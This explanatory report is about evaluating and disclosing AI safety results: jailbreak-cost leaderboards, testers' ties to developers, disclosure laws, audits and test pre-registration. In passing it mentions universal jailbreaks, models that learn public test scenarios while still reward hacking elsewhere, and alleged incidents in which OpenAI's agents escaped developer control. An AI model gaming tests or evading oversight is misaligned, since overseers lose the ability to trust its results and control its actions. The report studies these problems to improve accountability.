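FAR.AI, a research non-profit, compares safeguards by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to get past them. In July 2026 it launched the AI Security Leaderboard with results for four models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It made 1,500 attacks on each model, most assembled at random and the rest with expert guidance.

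FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated cost of finding one was more than a hundred times higher for the two strongest models than for the weakest. The true gap may be larger, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the strongest models and can give only a minimum cost for them.

Cost is a sensible measure because attackers can keep trying, and a low success rate offers little protection if each attempt is nearly free. But these estimates are for an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. More skilled attackers would probably find more ways in, and version 1.0 leaves out the more complex attacks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the tests also didn't measure how useful the answers would be to a real attacker.

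FAR.AI published a minimal standard alongside the ranking, listing attacks that a model should withstand. The list includes only attacks that other developers already defend against, so a developer that falls short can't easily argue that nobody knows how to stop them. The standard partly fills a gap identified by a GovAI technical report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which found no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

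MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests, measures ordinary safety and safety under attack separately. Its AILuminate test gives a language model a safety grade. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a second test, the Jailbreak Benchmark. This test uses that kind of result as a baseline, then attacks the system and judges the new answers by the same criteria.

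Readers need a system's scores both in normal use and under attack, because the drop between them can mislead on its own. Suppose system A gives safe answers 99% of the time in normal use and 80% under attack, while system B scores 82% and 79%. A drops 19 points and B drops three, but A is safer in both conditions.

### Testers' ties to the companies they rank

Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls its findings, but it also does business with developers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it advertises private attacks on a customer's models and training that makes models safer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor an earlier Gray Swan contest with a prize pool of $171,800. Gray Swan also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government testers to design a March 2026 comparison of 13 models (Dziemian, 2026,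 *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Zico Kolter, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

These ties don't show that the tracker's results are wrong. Nvidia helped develop 12 of its 17 tests, and Nvidia's own Nemotron model did worst on prompt injection, which is some evidence against favouritism. Practice is a more likely problem than favouritism. If a developer hires Gray Swan to attack its model and then fixes what the testers find, the model will probably do better on Gray Swan's public tests, even if nobody leaks a question. Part of that improvement will be real, but a rival that hired a different testing company would have had less help with this ranking. Gray Swan could make this easier to judge by marking which ranked companies are its customers.

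FAR.AI also has ties to developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that it tests models for developers before release. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, used to work at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in the ranking. FAR.AI shared its findings with all the companies before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. It didn't name the leaderboard's funders in either of its announcements.

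Selection can distort outsiders' results too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe non-disclosure agreements that stop researchers from publishing the weaknesses they find, and usage policies that forbid them to look for any. If one developer enforces such terms strictly and another doesn't, the stricter developer's models may appear to have fewer flaws.

### Training a model to pass

A developer can train its model to do better on a public test, and to some extent it should. Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", which can only happen if companies try to improve their scores. But the improvement is worth very little if the model has learned to recognise the 25 test scenarios and still cheats elsewhere.

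New scenarios can show whether a model has improved generally or only on the public tests. Suppose its rate of reward hacking falls from 60% to 5% on the public scenarios, but only from 60% to 40% on a fresh set of equal difficulty. Then only 20 of the 55 percentage points of improvement carried over to scenarios it hadn't seen. To make this check, a tester has to withhold or replace some of its material. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and plans to update its standard as attacks and defences change.

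A developer's private test has the same problem, because the developer knows the questions. OpenAI can train against the failures it finds with its own prompts, and outsiders have no hidden half of the test to compare against. A partly secret common test is clearly better on this point than a developer's own figure.

### Unreleased models, hidden abilities and missing risks

Public leaderboards can include only models that outsiders can use, so they miss dangerous behaviour that occurs before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and models that are never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Some outside testers do get early access, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days with a model instead of weeks. Computing costs are also making good security tests too expensive to build.

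Outsiders also rarely see what a model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic went further than usual by relaxing their filters for each other, but the models still had their safety training.

Models with downloadable weights are an exception, since anyone can run them without a company's filters, and this complicates comparisons with closed models. Gray Swan found that open models were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection, but closed products may have extra filters. The comparison can therefore fairly reflect what an attacker faces but be a poor guide to which company trained its model better. Kolter argues that anyone who hosts an open model needs good behaviour built into it, which is true, but hosts can also add their own filters.

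A common suite leaves out some risks too. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and concluded that they had significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They want testers to state which risks their tests can and can't measure. Otherwise, a company that comes first on 17 tests can look safe in general, even though its most serious fault may be one that nobody has built a test for. Adding more tests helps, but a suite that works on every developer's model will tend to leave out risks specific to one company's product.

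### When to prefer a common test to a developer's figure

To rank released models on one kind of behaviour, readers should usually give a common test more weight than developers' own figures. They should first check that the tester's software worked properly with every model and that the gap between scores is larger than chance would produce. If a developer objects that the test used the wrong settings, the tester's best reply is to rerun it with the developer's preferred settings and publish both scores.

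The developer's figure is more useful when it depends on access that outsiders lack, such as real conversations or a version of the model without safeguards. It also deserves more weight when it makes the model look worse than the common result does. A company has little reason to invent a failure, and its staff may have found a weakness that standard prompts missed.

If two competent tests disagree about a dangerous ability, the higher score usually deserves more weight. A model normally can't score well on hard questions without having the ability, unless the answers have leaked. Similarly, one confirmed jailbreak matters more than many failed attempts.

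Alder and Birch, the invented rivals, published failure rates of 4.1% and 1.2% from different tests. Suppose an outsider sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to both live products, and Alder's fails on 3% and Birch's on 6%. The margin of error for the difference is about two points, so a school choosing between the two chatbots should trust this result over the published rates and prefer Alder's. If the outsider also asks both products virology questions and they refuse every one, those refusals are much weaker evidence of ability than Alder's own score of 58%, which was above its danger threshold, and Birch's ability is still unknown.

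## Laws and outside checks that limit selection

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require large AI developers to report on some of their safety tests. None of these laws gives the public a list of every test a developer ran. They limit selection mainly by giving officials or auditors more information than the public gets.

### California's law and New York's version

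California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have adopted much of its wording. All three laws cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can leave out safety tests, because the law requires only facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It can put all of this in its system card.

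The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Flattery, bias and ordinary hallucinations fall outside this definition. If Alder, the invented company, were large enough for the law to apply, only four of its twelve results would clearly count: two on virology, one on hacking and one on chemical weapons. Alder could still withhold the results showing that its rate of unsafe replies is rising.

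The developer also has a large say in which tests it runs. The law covers assessments made under a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the developer writes and publishes. The published framework is binding, so a developer that promises a virology test and skips it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

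Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These descriptions resemble the notices Alder gave when it withheld a result. But the duty applies only to material removed from a document, so a developer doesn't have to explain why a test it never wrote up is missing.

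The ban on misleading statements may do more to limit selection. Suppose a company runs five tests of hacking skill, publishes the three reassuring ones and concludes that its model poses little catastrophic risk. That conclusion is arguably a materially misleading statement, even if all three scores are accurate. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and he would first have to learn about the two unpublished tests.

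Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The requirement could cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release, if OpenAI used it internally and assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so. The public can't obtain these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

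New York's version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same rules on test summaries, redactions and misleading statements, but raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The reports on internal use go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act also allows that office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so the office could probably demand a full list of tests without a new law.

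Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through an online portal by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. They must name their owners, offices and contacts, but the portal does not register their tests. A new centre at Binghamton University will test advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

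### Illinois's annual audits

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

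The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it published. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on company premises and can restrict the auditor's notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

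Illinois copied California's ban on misleading statements, and the audit covers compliance with the section containing it. An auditor can hardly judge whether a summary is misleading without knowing what the developer left out, so it has good grounds to ask for every test of catastrophic risk. But the act doesn't expressly require a full list, so a less demanding auditor might check only that the company has a framework, follows it and publishes its summaries on time.

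The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information it reviewed. Readers can check this description first to find out whether the auditor saw every test or only the published ones. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who knows everything in the report.

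Illinois also requires summaries of test results in a machine-readable format. This format would make it much easier to notice when a company reports a test for one model but not for the next.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test it, including with adversarial attacks, and record the results in technical documentation. The provider must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, but the act doesn't require it to publish the results.

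Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report by that deadline and the full report up to 15 business days later. The office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

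The code also requires the company to supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Officials can then compare a score with answers that the company didn't choose.

The public gets much less, because companies have to publish a summarised Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. European officials therefore see more of a company's results than Californian officials do, but the public has a weaker claim to see any of them than it does in California.

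The AI Office doesn't automatically receive a list of every test, but the Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is therefore $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

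| Law | What the public gets about tests | What officials get | Who could see the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries at release, for catastrophic risks only | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody by right |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | Nobody by right, but the state can add reporting duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same, plus the redacted audit report | The auditor, if the full list counts as necessary material |
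| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summarised report, where necessary | An unredacted Model Report | The AI Office, if it asks |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned a company's duty to follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

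California's November 2026 lawsuit is much larger. It concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

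SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the break-in may not have triggered this requirement. Most categories of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use the same categories.

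The suit is nevertheless partly about OpenAI's alleged failure to give a full account of the incidents it knew of. The California Attorney General's Office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the known incidents. The state alleges it received only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing "select" incidents.

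These are one side's claims, and no court has yet ruled on them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published about the break-in and promised to keep sharing information with the Attorney General.

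OpenAI's reports could be accurate and detailed without resolving the state's complaint, because a thorough account of one incident provides little information about the other 80 or so. If the state's version is right, even an investigator with a subpoena has so far obtained only the total number of incidents, without the details.

### The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024

Some promises that companies made before these laws were broader than the laws. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to publish a report for every significant new model, covering the safety evaluations they had conducted, its important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold details of dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.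 Read literally, the pledge covers most of Alder's twelve results.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in their assessments, and to be open about how they carried out these commitments. They could withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society, but they were still supposed to share the details with trusted bodies such as their own governments.

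Neither set of promises included penalties or assigned anyone to check compliance. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Sixty British politicians later wrote a letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, but they could do little else.

A large developer that did the same in California now would risk a penalty. If it had called the model experimental, as Google did with the March version, it might have a defence, because SB 53 doesn't count a model as deployed if outsiders receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. That defence would be weak for a model that anyone could use in a consumer app.

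### What an auditor needs to see

A reader can't tell whether a public summary is fair from the summary alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. It proposes that independent experts check companies' safety claims against confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

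The proposal sorts audits into four levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, which is the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. According to the paper, the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

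An auditor would need Alder's full record of tests, including tests of earlier versions, the unpublished scores, and the rule for choosing what to publish, to decide whether its system card is a fair summary. Alder could leave tests out of that record too. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors interview a company's staff and see how it allocates its computing power, which could help them check whether the record is complete.

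Automated tests use computing time, so the auditor could pick test jobs at random from Alder's computing logs and check that each is in the record. If 10% of the jobs were missing from the record, a sample of 30 would include at least one missing job about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30), but if only 1% were missing, it would do so 26% of the time. Spot checks would therefore expose a habit of hiding results much more reliably than a single hidden result, unless the auditor also checked every test that was important to the release.

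Companies have good reason to worry about such access, since a leak could expose their methods or a model's weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site under strict non-disclosure agreements. It also proposes standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a public-interest body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois's act has neither of these protections.

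The proposal acknowledges that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Audits also go out of date, and the proposal recommends that a finding lapse once its assumptions no longer hold. This is a problem for annual audits because a developer may replace its main model several times a year. Several of the proposal's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from an audit requirement. That is a reason to examine the recommended scale of auditing, but it doesn't weaken the argument that a fair check needs confidential material.

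### Reviews that developers have allowed

OpenAI set out its terms for outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy before they publish it. OpenAI offers to pay them, and the payment does not depend on their results.

Some review is necessary if testers are to see confidential material, but OpenAI's agreement with METR on GPT-5.6 Sol also gave OpenAI a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions. A better contract would limit the company to a short list of grounds for removing text and let the tester announce that the company had removed something. It could also send disputes to a third party.

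Anthropic has given reviewers access to unredacted reports. In 2025 METR reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, and agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, outside experts review certain Risk Reports in unredacted or minimally redacted form and publish their assessment.

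Review of the unredacted text is a strong check on redaction, because the reviewer can tell the public whether the hidden passages change the conclusion. It is a weaker check on selection, because Anthropic's staff choose the evidence for a Risk Report before the reviewer reads the report.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see tests as they happen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such "embedded" evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Anthropic committed to having them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

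A company would find it much harder to hide a failed test from embedded evaluators than from annual auditors, because embedded evaluators are there when the test fails. But people who spend months alongside a company's staff may also come to share their view of what matters. The evaluators would need a guaranteed right to publish, or at least to report to a regulator, because otherwise the company could still keep them from disclosing what they saw.

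The pledge has not settled disputes over access. Two months later, California was still complaining in court that OpenAI wouldn't provide full details of its incidents. An embedded evaluator might well have those details, but the pledge is voluntary and gives the state no right to them.

### Registering tests in advance

A developer could also list its tests in a public register before running them, with the scoring rule and threshold for each. Readers could then see whether any result was missing or any threshold had changed.

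The main precedent comes from medicine, where selective publication had exaggerated the benefits of antidepressants. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless their organisers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law required the organisers of many trials to register them on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally to post the results within a year of collecting the main data.

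Many organisers have missed the deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. The organisers had posted 41% of the results on time and 64% by the time of the study. The government could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it hadn't yet fined anyone.

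Registration also hasn't stopped researchers from changing what they report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. In 58 of them, researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The COMPare team wrote to the journals to correct the misreporting.

Researchers could count these failures only because the register existed. DeVito and colleagues used it to identify about 1,500 trials with overdue results. Nobody can draw up such a list for AI safety tests.

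Some evidence also suggests that registration makes published results more honest. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large, publicly funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, only two did. Other changes, such as better standard care for patients in comparison groups, may have contributed, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers could no longer pick a favourable outcome afterwards.

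An AI register would be harder to run than a drug trial register, because a drug trial takes years and an automated safety test may take an hour. A developer could run the test privately and register it only if the model passed. To prevent this, an outside body could hold back fresh questions until the developer registers the test. Auditors could also compare the registration date with the computing logs.

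Developers also run tests constantly during training, and registering every run would bury the important ones. A workable rule might cover only the tests that inform a decision to release a model. For each, the entry would need to give:

- the exact test, the number of questions and the grader
- the model version and test configuration, including safeguards and the number of attempts
- the threshold and what the developer will do if the model crosses it
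- the date by which it will publish the score, and any exceptions.

The developer could run any number of other tests, but would have to state how many it ran and label any results it published from them as exploratory. If it changed the model after a failed test, it would register the new attempt separately, so that readers could count how many attempts failed before one passed.

Some entries would reveal plans for an unreleased model or describe a dangerous test. The developer could keep these sealed by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of the entry. Nobody can work out the text from the code if the entry also includes a long random number. When the developer releases the entry, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The register would have to number the sealed entries and require the developer to open all of them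 on a fixed date, perhaps to a regulator. Otherwise a developer could seal 20 thresholds and reveal only the one that suited its result.

The frameworks that state laws require already limit selection a little, because companies must describe publicly how they set thresholds. The frameworks don't have to name each test or commit the company to publishing the score. A regulator could require large developers to attach a dated list of planned tests to the framework and to account for every test on it in the system card. Experience with drug trials suggests that the regulator would also need to check the list and fine companies that ignored it.

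### Secrecy in official testing

Government testing can be selective too. The White House has not published its August 2026 framework for testing AI models. It may make sense to keep test questions secret, but it is much harder to justify withholding the rules on which models the government tests and what happens when one fails. Without those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

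NIST has also left a safety study unpublished. In October 2024 it took part in a two-day exercise in which researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to Will Knight's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025) in *Wired*. They also found that parts of NIST's guidance on AI risks were hard to apply in such tests.

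NIST had a report on the exercise ready around the end of the Biden administration but didn't publish it. People familiar with the matter told Knight that the agency held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. NIST didn't respond to his request for comment, so the motive rests on their accounts. One participant argued that publishing the report would have helped others learn how the guidance could and couldn't be used. If the reported motive is right, it didn't justify withholding the report. The agency could have removed any attacks that still worked and published the rest.
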